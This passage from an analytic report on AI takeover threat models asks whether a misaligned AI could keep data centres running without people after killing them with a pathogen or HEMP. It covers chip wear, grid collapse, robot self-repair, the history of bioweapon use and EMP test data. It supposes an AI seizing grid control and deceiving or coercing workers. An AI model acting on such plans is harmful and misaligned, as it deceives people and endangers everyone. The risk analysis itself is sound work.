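Losses also depend on how the chips are arranged, often eight to a server. If one dead chip disabled its whole server, then at an annual chip failure rate of 9 per cent, only about 2 per cent of servers would be left after five years, even though 62 per cent of the chips still worked. Software that can keep a server running on seven chips avoids most of that loss, and researchers are actively developing it. An AI could also keep some chips switched off as spares. On these figures, a large stock of chips could remain useful for years without repairs, provided it had power and cooling.

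### Why power or cooling would probably fail first

If the electricity lasted for a month after most workers had died, less than 1 per cent of the chips would have failed by then, at a loss of 9 per cent a year. The rest would still be in working order but would stop running when the power went off.

A large grid would probably run unattended for days or weeks rather than years, though nobody has tested this. Gas-fired stations usually store little fuel on site, and coal stockpiles run down. When a fault occurs, protective devices disconnect a line or a generator, which puts more strain on those still connected. Restarting a grid after a collapse takes crews at many sites working in a set order. Data centres can add to the strain on a weakened grid. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that power demand can change by tens of megawatts at once when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop together.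 Backup generators would help only while their fuel lasted.

An AI that controlled the grid's software could do better than this by cutting off nearly every other customer and reserving the remaining power for itself. A data centre beside a hydroelectric dam, or one with its own solar panels and batteries, would need no fuel and might run for months, or conceivably years.

Its weak point would then be equipment that it has only a few of. A hall that loses a tenth of its chips can still do nine-tenths of its work, but it stops if it loses its main pump or switchboard. If a site has 20 essential pieces of equipment, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that all 20 survive the first year is 36 per cent, and the chance that they all survive five years is below 1 per cent. If the site had two of each, and either one could do the job, its chance of still running after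 five years would rise to about 35 per cent. These figures are also invented, but engineers are familiar with the pattern. Duplicates keep a site running while failed equipment is repaired, but without repairs the duplicates eventually fail too.

### How soon AI could do without people

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills. Lee puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

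*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) presents the economic case for a fast transition. Binder, who works on risks from AI and biology at the funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. Today the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, because extra factories are of limited use without workers to staff them. An automated economy could put most of its output into more factories and robots. Binder finds that its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction time is included.

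Binder expects growth to be slower at first, with overall production taking several years to double, because there are now few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year on a similar schedule.

All this begins only when AI can do the cognitive work that people do. Binder thinks current systems are not close to that, and writes that nobody knows whether it will happen in 2030 or 2050. A few years of building would fit Cotra's forecast if it happened in 2030, but her forecast would be wrong by a wide margin if it took until 2050. Binder's calculation is good evidence that shortages of raw materials and factories would not hold automation back for very long, but it doesn't show when the process will start.

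Part of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited more by their bodies or by their control, and Cotra and Binder both think it is control. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that fairly simple machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well. He also mentions a child-sized humanoid robot that the Chinese company Unitree sells for about $13,500. Lee replies that human hands have many touch sensors and very fine control, and that no robot on sale comes close to matching them.

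Lee is also concerned that robots wear out. Six years ago he reported on a company whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still haven't spread that widely, and he suspects that repair costs are among the reasons. A humanoid robot would be of little use if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor.

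This concern matters more for self-sufficiency than for business. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. A company could profit from that robot even if it lasted only a year and people did all the repairs. An AI without people would need its robots to repair one another. Suppose a robot works for 160 hours between breakdowns. If each repair, including making the parts, takes 40 hours of robot labour, a quarter of the fleet's working time is spent on repairs. If each repair takes 200 hours, the fleet cannot maintain itself. Robot sales could therefore boom for years without making AI much less dependent on people.

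AI systems might also end their dependence on human workers without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a very capable AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she won't put a very low probability on it. Shulman raised a similar idea with Patel, since living things multiply quickly without factories, though he preferred to stress scenarios that need fewer inventions. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find some way to do without human workers, but he thinks it could take decades.

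Robot wear will probably take longer to solve than robot control, because a better AI model does not by itself make a motor last longer. Even so, ten years is a long time at the current pace of AI research, and a defender could not safely ignore Cotra's forecast.

### Whether a small workforce would be enough

An AI might not have to replace everyone. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots, in the society of directed workers that she and Lee discuss. Lee agrees that such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of people, largely because the work is spread across the world. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

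Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. By the same arithmetic, if a pandemic left 1 per cent of the workforce, the survivors could support production at a fifth of its original level, provided they had the right skills and were in the right places. With no survivors, production would stop. An AI that had killed its workers could therefore be destroyed by a gap in automation that would hardly slow a growing economy.

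Cotra thinks that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, relying on a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers becomes a serious possibility. Some of them might not know whom they were working for. Shulman suggested to Patel that an AI could steal cryptocurrency and use it to hire people over the internet under false pretences.

Hiring people in this way would be much harder after a collapse, when money might buy very little. The AI would have to provide food, clean water and medicine, and it would need more people to produce them. Coerced workers would also have some power. If only one surviving technician could repair the pumps, the AI could not carry out its threats against that person, because nobody else could keep the pumps working. However, survivors would want electricity for themselves, so many would try to keep a power station running without any threat,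 and an AI on the same grid would benefit from their work.

The reply is most convincing if the AI needs to keep only one data centre and its power supply running while it builds robots. It could manage without newly made chips for a long time. Epoch AI estimated that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together had computing power equivalent to more than two million Nvidia H100 chips, and the total has grown since. A site with 100,000 chips that lost 9 per cent of them a year would need about 9,000 replacements annually. Salvage from abandoned data centres could supply these for decades if the parts were compatible and somebody could fetch them. Losing the chip factories would therefore stop such an AI from growing well before it put the AI's survival at risk.

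Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers applies to all of today's AI systems and the industries that supply them, so it is too high for a single site. Nobody appears to have estimated how many people one site would need. The workers would have to include electricians, mechanics and people to feed them, and they would have to keep working until robots could take over. For an isolated site, that might take much longer than the several years Binder expects a whole economy to need for its first doubling. The AI would also have to choose and protect these people before the disease reached them. Otherwise, its survival would depend on whether enough people with those skills happened to live through the pandemic near a working power station.

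## Historical cases: how human attackers dealt with weapons that could harm them

Human attackers have always depended on other people, so the usability condition predicts that most would avoid diseases that could spread to their own side. The record partly fits this prediction, since groups that have attacked with germs or poisons mostly used ones that do not pass from person to person. It is harder to tell whether fear of infection explains this, because attackers who lacked skill or wanted to harm only a few people might have chosen the same agents.

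There are also few cases to study. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Transformer, early 2026). *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015) summarises a review by Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, who found that many attacks described in the literature never happened. He also found that illicit use of biological agents was more common than many people realise, but had limited effects.

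### Attackers with little to fear from the disease

In 1346 a Mongol army was besieging Caffa, a Genoese port in Crimea, when plague broke out among its troops. The army then used the disease against the city, as Thalassinou, Tsiamis and colleagues (2015) recount in *Biological Warfare Plan in the 17th Century*. The besiegers were already dying of plague, so spreading it further added very little to the danger they faced.

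In 1763, the British commander in North America, Sir Jeffery Amherst, urged his officers to spread smallpox among Native Americans who were fighting the British. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) treats this as a documented case of deliberate infection. About a hundred Native Americans died in the Ohio Country that year, but Transformer notes that nobody can say how many of those deaths the plan caused.

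During the American Revolutionary War, the British army inoculated its soldiers against smallpox. The American troops had no such protection at first and suffered outbreaks. George Washington feared that the British might infect his men on purpose, and in 1777 he ordered the inoculation of his entire army. Historians cannot determine whether the British ever deliberately infected American troops, but Washington's concern made sense because immune soldiers could have spread smallpox with little danger to themselves.

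### Japan's attacks and the Soviet programme

Japan's biological weapons programme began in 1932 under Shiro Ishii, an army doctor who reasoned that a weapon must be powerful if other countries had banned it. His main research centre, Unit 731, was in occupied north-eastern China and grew to about 3,000 staff. The army used disease against Soviet troops in 1939 and against Chinese soldiers and civilians until the end of the Second World War. The diseases included plague and cholera, which can both spread among people.

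Nobody knows how many people these attacks killed. Frischknecht, in *The History of Biological Warfare*, puts deaths from all twentieth-century biological warfare at several tens of thousands, most of them in China. The historian Sheldon Harris, whose work is described in the Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII*, estimated that the Japanese attacks alone killed hundreds of thousands. Japanese authorities destroyed many of the records after the surrender. The United States then gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data. According to *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, the first public evidence came from a Soviet publication in 1950.

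The attacks also harmed Japan's own army. Tsuneishi, in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, documents more than 10,000 Japanese military casualties, including 1,700 deaths, from the 1942 attacks in Zhejiang province. This is the clearest known case of blowback from a biological weapon. Grunden and Tuovinen report that the attacks continued for the rest of the war, which suggests that fear of infection did not govern Japan's choices. Commanders may have become more cautious about where they used disease, but the records that might have shown this were destroyed.

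The attackers may have carried on partly because the people making the decisions were not the ones who fell ill. While soldiers died in Zhejiang, Ishii had a mansion in Harbin and travelled to work in an armoured limousine. Losses restrain an attacker only if the decision-maker cares about them, and a commander who is careless with his soldiers' lives may barely notice this kind of blowback.

The Soviet Union went further in developing contagious weapons, though nobody has confirmed that it used them. In 1974, two years after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, its government set up a secret organisation called Biopreparat, which grew to 47 sites and more than 30,000 employees. The diseases it worked on included smallpox and Ebola. According to *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present*, the Soviet Union also completed a plague weapon, whereas the United States ended its programme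 without producing plague weapons in significant quantities.

The Soviet population was as vulnerable to smallpox as any other, but the risk of infection did not stop the government from building smallpox weapons. It might still have stopped the government from using them. Even if a weapon would badly hurt its own people, a state may keep it to threaten others or as a last resort in a war it is already losing.

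In April 1979, an accident at a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax and caused 68 known deaths. People catch anthrax from spores and do not normally pass it on, so the outbreak stayed local. The same accident with smallpox could have been far worse, because countries around the world were then ending routine vaccination. Soviet officials blamed contaminated livestock feed. Only in 1992 did President Yeltsin acknowledge the accident and a team of American and Russian scientists establish that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. The Soviet government continued its biological weapons programme despite the deaths in one of its own cities.

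### Why other states held back

Germany had a small biological weapons programme during the Second World War but did not use such weapons on a large scale. American intelligence officers later attributed this to Hitler's opposition, but Grunden and Tuovinen think he more likely feared retaliation or saw practical difficulties. *Chemical and biological weapons*, an editorial from July 2026, also suggests that concern about retaliation in kind may explain why no country used biological weapons on a mass scale in that war.

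The history of chemical weapons fits this explanation. Italy used mustard gas in Abyssinia in 1935, Japan used chemical weapons more than 2,000 times in China, and Iraq used them against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. None of the victims could do much to retaliate in kind when the attacks began. Germany developed new nerve agents but did not use them on the battlefield against the Allies, who had large stocks of chemical weapons. It did use poison gas to murder prisoners in its death camps, where nobody could retaliate.

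Most of the evidence that states held back for fear of the consequences concerns fear of retaliation rather than of harm from their own weapons. It therefore offers little reassurance about an attacker who expects to remain anonymous and so has little reason to fear retaliation.

Britain planned to use anthrax against German livestock, but only if Germany attacked with biological weapons first. Its tests showed that an agent can cause lasting harm at home even if it isn't contagious. Gruinard, the Scottish island where the tests took place, was under quarantine until 1986, and the government did not declare it free of anthrax until 1990.

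The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in November 1969, when President Nixon ordered the stockpiles destroyed and restricted research to defence. Few governments have come closer to citing the risk to their own side as a reason for giving up a weapon. Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics.

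Fear of blowback was probably not the only reason the United States gave up biological weapons. Grunden and Tuovinen connect the decision with growing pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and the defoliant Agent Orange in Vietnam. The human diseases they list from the wartime American programme seldom pass from person to person, so fear of an epidemic cannot fully explain why the United States gave up those agents too. It also had a powerful nuclear deterrent, which made biological weapons easier to do without. Nixon's statement shows that his government expected the public to accept blowback as a reason, but not that it was the deciding one.

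### Groups and individuals

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult, a religious community in Oregon, deliberately gave people food poisoning with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill and none died. The cult wanted to keep local voters at home during a county election. A disease that spread across the country would not have served that purpose any better, and it would have drawn far more police attention. The cult's aim is therefore enough to explain its choice of salmonella, whether or not its members feared infection.

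Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had much larger ambitions. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, believed the cult had to bring about the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman's *Existential Terrorism* (2023), the cult turned to violence after failing to win seats in parliament, and then sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Emerging and re-emerging infectious diseases* records the cult's failed attempts to attack with botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that does not spread between people. On 20 March 1995, the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Kallenborn and Ackerman report 13 deaths and thousands of injuries, while Transformer reports 14 deaths.

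Lack of skill explains Aum Shinrikyo's rejection of contagious diseases better than concern for the public does, since the cult hoped to start an apocalyptic war. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), experts cite Aum as a group that might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible at the time.

Anthrax letters sent through the US mail in 2001 killed five people. Investigators came to suspect Bruce Ivins, a scientist who studied anthrax, but he died before any trial, and the sender's aim remains uncertain. If Ivins was responsible, he used the agent he knew best and could get most easily. The letters were addressed to particular people, which suggests that the sender did not want an epidemic.

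The best evidence that blowback affected a group's choice concerns al-Qaeda. After 2001, American forces in Afghanistan found documents and facilities from an early al-Qaeda programme to develop anthrax weapons. According to Righetti, both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS) directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, neither of which spreads from person to person. One argument he reports is that a contagious disease would risk killing people the groups regarded as their own. That seems plausible, since both claimed to fight on behalf of Muslims everywhere.

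However, al-Qaeda also had a practical reason to prefer simpler weapons. Righetti mentions that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical about using several aircraft in the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the plan was large and complex. With those doubts, it might have avoided a contagious virus even if all its supporters had been immune.

### Fear of infection and its rivals

Some of the pattern could be chance. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts six diseases or groups of diseases in its highest category of bioterrorism threats. Three can spread between people (plague, smallpox and some haemorrhagic fevers), and the other three normally don't. If Aum, al-Qaeda and the sender of the anthrax letters had each picked from that list at random, the chance that all three picked an agent that doesn't normally spread between people would have been one in eight. Attackers don't choose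 weapons at random, but three choices are still weak evidence of a pattern.

More evidence supports the explanation that biological weapons are hard to obtain. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Only 26 of the 130 attempts involving biological agents succeeded (20 per cent), compared with 237 of the 451 other attempts (53 per cent). These rates are probably too high, because failed attempts are more likely to go unnoticed. Still, the gap suggests that terrorists have found biological weapons harder to obtain than the alternatives. Righetti also reports that many sources attribute the absence of terrorist attacks with contagious agents to the difficulty of making such agents.

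Lack of skill does not fully explain why attacks are rare. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet hardly any of these people have attacked anyone. Most people do not want to kill strangers. That helps explain why so few attack, but not why those who do choose one agent over another.

The best test of whether fear of infection affects the choice of weapon would be an attacker with the resources to develop either contagious or non-contagious agents. Only the Soviet and American programmes come close. The Soviet Union developed contagious agents in quantity, while the United States relied mainly on non-contagious ones. Fear of infection may therefore have influenced the United States, but it did not stop the Soviet Union. Among the groups and individuals, it helps to explain only al-Qaeda's choice,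 and the difficulty of making a contagious weapon might be enough to explain that choice on its own.

### Attackers who expect to die or want everyone to die

Al-Qaeda's hijackers gave up their own lives, but the organisation still seems to have cared about the deaths of fellow Muslims. Lone attackers may feel this restraint less because, as Righetti notes, they have fewer allies and fewer people they regard as their own. He also cites evidence of online communities that openly discuss using pathogens and accept the deaths of bystanders. But lone attackers usually choose simpler plots, so those with the least reason to avoid a contagious disease may also be the least able to produce one.

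A few people have wanted to kill all or nearly all of humanity. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts such people into types and gives historical examples of each. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want this because of mental illness, despair or some private system of belief. They think a group would be much more likely to succeed than one person, but they expect groups with this aim to be much rarer, because their members must share an ideology that calls for it, and few ideologies do.

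Even people who want almost everyone dead may want something to survive, and that affects which weapons suit them. RISE, an American group of the early 1970s, hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that such a group would not want to make the planet uninhabitable. RISE's members would also have needed protection from their own weapon. Aum's leader likewise expected to survive the apocalypse.

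The most extreme environmentalists want to avoid harming other species. An article published in *Earth First! Journal* in 1989 called for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and affect no other species. The Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humanity as a disease of the planet, also wants humans gone. People with these views have much the same reason as a self-sufficient AI to prefer a pathogen to a nuclear war, because the pathogen would leave intact the things they value. By contrast, Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial civilisation and did not need everyone to die. Someone with his aims would want to destroy the power grid and the computers that depend on it.

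Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near or medium term. They base this mainly on their belief that the groups that want to do so have so far fallen well short of the ability.

Estimates of how many people want to cause an epidemic vary enormously. Righetti compares several ways to estimate how many people per million would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus to cause one.

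| Basis of the estimate | People per million per year |
|---|---|
| Known attempts with unconventional weapons | About 0.01 |
| Comparison with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 |
| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, and how often such people turn violent | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, about biologists with doctorates and laboratory training | At most 1 to 100 |
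| The same survey, about people with a first degree in science or a related subject | At most 0.01 to 100 |

The lowest figure in the table is five million times smaller than the highest. Righetti settles on 0.3 per million for the biologists, 0.03 for the science graduates and 0.01 for others, and says each could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He gives the survey less weight because some of its answers seemed unreasonably high to him.

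All the estimates indicate the intention is very rare, but they cannot show how much of that rarity comes from fear of infection. Someone who never tried because the work seemed too hard looks the same in the data as someone who never tried because they were afraid of killing their family.

### Why past restraint may not last

Under the usability condition, an attacker may reject a weapon because the loss to the attacker is high or because the attack will probably fail. Nearly everyone who considered a contagious weapon in the past had a poor chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that success would be worth 100 to an attacker who expects to lose 10. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is only 5, so the attacker holds back. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected gain is 50, so the same attacker goes ahead. Past restraint is therefore weak evidence of future restraint.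 An observer who saw only the first decision might attribute it to fear of infection, even though the expected loss was small.

The desire to attack may also grow as the work becomes easier. Righetti thinks someone is more likely to spend three months on a project with a 20 per cent chance of success than a year on one with a 1 per cent chance. If he is right, some people who would ignore the danger of infection are missing from the historical record because they never thought an attack was worth attempting.

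Other attempts are missing from the record because nobody reported them. The police may keep a foiled plot secret, and attackers who give up rarely announce it. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a catalogue of illicit biological use since 1900, separates allegations that led to convictions from those that did not. Public sources list about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, about 30 times the rate of listed incidents. Nobody can check that figure, but ricin is well known and the United States has a large police force, so records of secret work on contagious agents are unlikely to be more complete.

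Motives also change from decade to decade. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. Although COVID-19 showed how much harm a contagious disease can do, it does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or ISIS. This is mildly reassuring about those two organisations, but we cannot infer from it what a lone attacker or a future movement would want.

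The attackers in these cases were all human, so the cases do not directly test how a misaligned AI would behave. The attackers had bodies and usually had people they cared about, but several still accepted the risk of infection.

For human attackers, the number of people able to make a weapon that could cause an epidemic matters as much as the share who would want to. Righetti puts the chance that at least one person with the necessary ability tries to cause an epidemic at about 1 per cent a year (range 0.1 to 8 per cent). If ten times as many people had that ability and were no more inclined to use it, the chance would rise to nearly 10 per cent a year. Even if fear of infection stopped nine out of ten would-be attackers, a tenfold increase in the number of capable people would cancel that effect.

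## Physical tests: what an electromagnetic pulse does to electronics and power grids

Nobody has ever attacked a country with a HEMP, so there is no history of attackers choosing or rejecting one. The evidence about its effects comes from nuclear tests in 1962, a solar storm in 1989, and later laboratory tests and computer models. This evidence helps show whether a self-sufficient AI could tolerate the damage from its own HEMP, for which the usability table had only invented figures. If most servers would survive a pulse, the AI would have less reason to prefer a pathogen to a HEMP.

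### How one explosion produces three pulses

E1 begins with gamma rays, which carry only about 0.1 per cent of the explosion's energy. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) describes how these rays travel down into denser air, mostly between 40 and 20 kilometres above the ground, and knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths in the same direction, and together they act like the current in a radio mast and send out a radio wave. The wave and the gamma rays both move at the speed of light, so electrons freed lower down strengthen the wave just as it passes them.

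In the standard description of E1, the field at the hardest-hit spot on the ground reaches 50,000 volts per metre in a few billionths of a second, and the pulse is about 23 billionths of a second wide. Its field is about 73,500 times as strong as that of a 10,000-watt FM radio transmitter a mile away, but the transmitter delivers the same energy in about three minutes. E1 is dangerous because its energy arrives so quickly. Most places would receive much less than the peak. In one example that Savage and colleagues calculated, the average field over the exposed area was about 12 per cent of the maximum.

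E2 comes from gamma rays that arrive later because they scattered in the air or were produced by neutrons from the weapon. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, puts the E2 field at about 100 volts per metre and expects no effect on the transmission system.

E3 arises because the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the hot debris then rises through that field and disturbs it further. These changes create a weak electric field along the ground, of at most tens of volts per kilometre, which can last for a minute or more.

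The voltage across a short conductor is roughly the field multiplied by the conductor's length, so the pulses threaten different equipment. An E3 field of 40 volts per kilometre produces less than a thousandth of a volt across a centimetre of wiring, but 4,000 volts along a 100-kilometre power line. The current it drives also flows in one direction for many seconds. Transformers work on alternating current, so a steady current can make them overheat or disturb the grid until its voltage collapses. E1 can produce hundreds of volts across a single centimetre, but it ends so quickly that the voltage grows little once a line is longer than about a kilometre. E2 is between them in strength and duration, and ordinary lightning protection handles much the same threat.

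### The tests of 1962

Late on 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. At that moment some street lights went out in Honolulu, about 1,445 kilometres away. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, Vittitoe (1989) reports that about 30 strings of lights failed, roughly 1 per cent of the system's total. A severe storm typically knocked out about four. The failed parts were small lead discs that worked somewhat like fuses. The bulbs survived, and a repairman could fix each string in about five minutes.

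One rival explanation was that the flash, which lit up the night sky, had triggered light-sensitive switches that turned the lamps off. Vittitoe rejected it because the switches had built-in delays and a witness overlooking part of the island saw no lamps go out. He calculated that the pulse's voltage only just reached the level needed to damage the discs, which would explain why so few strings failed. Savage and colleagues cite an estimate that the pulse drove 140 amps through strings that could fail at 14 amps. With a margin that wide, more strings should have failed, unless only a small share were vulnerable.

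Savage and colleagues also list burglar alarms and air-raid sirens that went off and a microwave communications link that failed. But Honolulu was near the edge of the exposed area. Vittitoe estimates the peak field there at 5,600 volts per metre, to within a factor of two. That is about a ninth of the standard worst case, so a city closer to the explosion could have suffered much more damage.

The Soviet Union carried out its tests over inhabited land. On 22 October 1962, in Test 184, it exploded a 300-kiloton weapon 290 kilometres above central Kazakhstan, and it exploded two more of the same size at lower heights within the next ten days. *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 1998) examines the failure of a 500-kilometre overhead communications line, which stopped working because its protective devices were damaged.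 According to Savage and colleagues, a buried line more than 600 kilometres from the point below the explosion also failed. Power-line insulators broke, some lines fell to the ground, and diesel generators and antenna systems had problems.

Most people outside the Soviet defence establishment heard of this damage only in 1994, and some details are still unclear. The engineer Jerry Emanuelson, in *Soviet Test 184*, finds good support for reports that the pulse started a fire at a power station in Karaganda. The only evidence he found that the station was destroyed is one sentence in the notes of a 1995 meeting. He also describes the failure of a buried 1,000-kilometre power cable but doubts that such a cable could have worked. The cable may be the line that Savage and colleagues describe as a communications line.

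The generators matter most for data centres, which rely on diesel backup when the grid fails. Emanuelson quotes the Soviet scientist Vladimir Loborev as saying that the pulse pierced the insulation at a weak point and the machine's own voltage then burned through it. The pulse needed only enough energy to start the damage. Generators usually broke down some time after the explosion, so one that seemed fine immediately afterwards could still fail.

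These tests are an uncertain guide to modern equipment. In 1962 most electronics used vacuum tubes and bulky mechanical switches, often in heavy metal cases. Today's circuits work at a few volts or less and control far more of the grid, so Savage and colleagues expect E1 to be a bigger problem now. According to The Space Review, modern chips are about a million times more sensitive to E1 than early-1960s electronics. Even if that figure is right, it applies to chips rather than complete machines, in which a case, a filter or protection against static electricity can keep much of the pulse away from the chips. The tests prove that a HEMP can damage equipment hundreds of kilometres away, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of modern equipment would fail.

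### The Quebec storm of 1989

On 13 March 1989, a geomagnetic storm, the natural counterpart of E3, took Quebec's power grid from normal operation to complete collapse in 92 seconds, according to Emanuelson. He compares such events by how fast the magnetic field at the ground changes. The Quebec storm reached 480 nanoteslas per minute, Test 184 reached 1,300 near Karaganda, and a storm in 1921 reached 4,800.

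By this measure the Soviet test was nearly three times as severe as the Quebec storm, but much shorter. Its E3 peaked after about 20 seconds and faded over the next minute or so, while a solar storm can continue for hours. Transformers take time to heat up, so a short pulse is less likely to ruin them, but it could still last long enough to bring down a grid that collapses in a minute and a half.

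Operators can restart a grid that has collapsed, but replacing large transformers takes far longer. Emanuelson cites studies in which a disturbance of 4,800 nanoteslas per minute would damage about 365 large transformers in the United States and leave 40 per cent of the population without power for four to ten years. Factories, many of them abroad, would have to make the replacements to order.

A solar storm also produces nothing like E1, so Quebec's operators did not have to restart the grid with damaged control equipment, as they might after a HEMP.

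### The dispute over the power grid

In April 2019, after a three-year study, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, found that a HEMP could damage a good deal of grid electronics and cause the voltage to collapse across a region, according to Power Magazine. The study did not support warnings of a national blackout lasting months or years. *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, in EPRI Journal, states that damage to critical substation equipment is unlikely to cause a blackout that is both nationwide and long-lasting.

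The EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to assess the threat, warned of widespread, long-lasting damage and thought that even a country with few nuclear weapons could threaten the survival of most Americans. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists, warned in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) that the United States would not protect its grid effectively if policymakers relied on the methods in EPRI's study.

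The disagreement is partly about how strong E3 is. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) contrasts the commission's peak of 85 volts per kilometre with EPRI's 35. Along a 100-kilometre line, those fields produce 8,500 and 3,500 volts. Earlier studies used 24 or 40 volts per kilometre, according to Lee and Overbye's *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid* (2018).

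The EMP Commission's *Recommended E3 Waveform for Critical Infrastructures* (2017) explains that the commission based its figure on Soviet measurements from two of the 1962 tests. EPRI used a field provided by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Measurements are valuable because so few exist, but they come from particular weapons and places and must be adjusted before they can be applied to the United States. A computer model can represent American conditions directly, but it can be checked only against data from the 1962 tests.

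The two sides also studied different attacks and different equipment. The task force objected that EPRI had assumed a single weapon. EPRI's study covered only the transmission system, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry power over long distances. It left out power stations, local distribution, and the gas, water and telephone networks the grid depends on. Horton, who led the work, told the EPRI Journal that nobody should conclude EPRI had solved the problem, because a HEMP "would hit everything."

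Much of the equipment that worries Savage and colleagues lies outside the transmission system. They report that strong pulses can make pinholes in the small transformers that serve local streets. A pulse can also start an arc across an insulator on a local line. The grid's own current then flows to the ground and may destroy the insulator. They worry less about E1's effect on high-voltage lines, which already carry large voltages and often have good lightning protection. EPRI could therefore be right about the transmission system even if local networks failed over a wide area.

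EPRI's answer to its narrow question is more convincing than the commission's prediction about whether most Americans would survive. That prediction requires the grid, water and food supplies to fail together and stay down for a long time, and no test has come close to showing this. But EPRI's result offers little reassurance about a HEMP as a whole, because it covers only one part of the grid and one explosion.

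The two sides now share more assumptions. The Department of Energy (2021) recommended standard pulses for assessing civilian infrastructure, for which the United States previously had no benchmarks. For E1, it adopted the existing international standard of 50,000 volts per metre. The department's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) advised infrastructure companies on using these pulses. EPRI has also reassessed transformer heating for 11 possible target locations, taking the strength of E3 from the department and its geographical pattern from the commission. This work narrows the disagreement about field strength, but it does not address attacks with several weapons or failures outside the transmission system.

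A data centre could lose its power even if EPRI is right. The generators at the Italian site described earlier can run for 48 hours without refuelling, so a three-day regional blackout would stop its computers unless more fuel arrived. Such a shutdown is enough to interrupt an AI, but permanently losing the AI would require a much longer blackout or damage to the computers.

### A server in a metal-clad building

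Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper that considers a HEMP as a last-resort measure against an AI, gives figures from which to estimate E1's effect on a server. At the peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

Vermeer thinks this could permanently damage small components connected to it. But a building with metal siding and no windows would provide about 20 decibels of shielding. A shield of *S* decibels divides the field by 10^(*S*/20), so 20 decibels reduces it to a tenth, 40 to a hundredth and 60 to a thousandth. The table applies this formula to conductors of three lengths inside the building.

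| Shielding | Field inside | Across 1 cm | Across 10 cm | Across 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 V/m | 500 V | 5,000 V | 50,000 V |
| 20 decibels | 5,000 V/m | 50 V | 500 V | 5,000 V |
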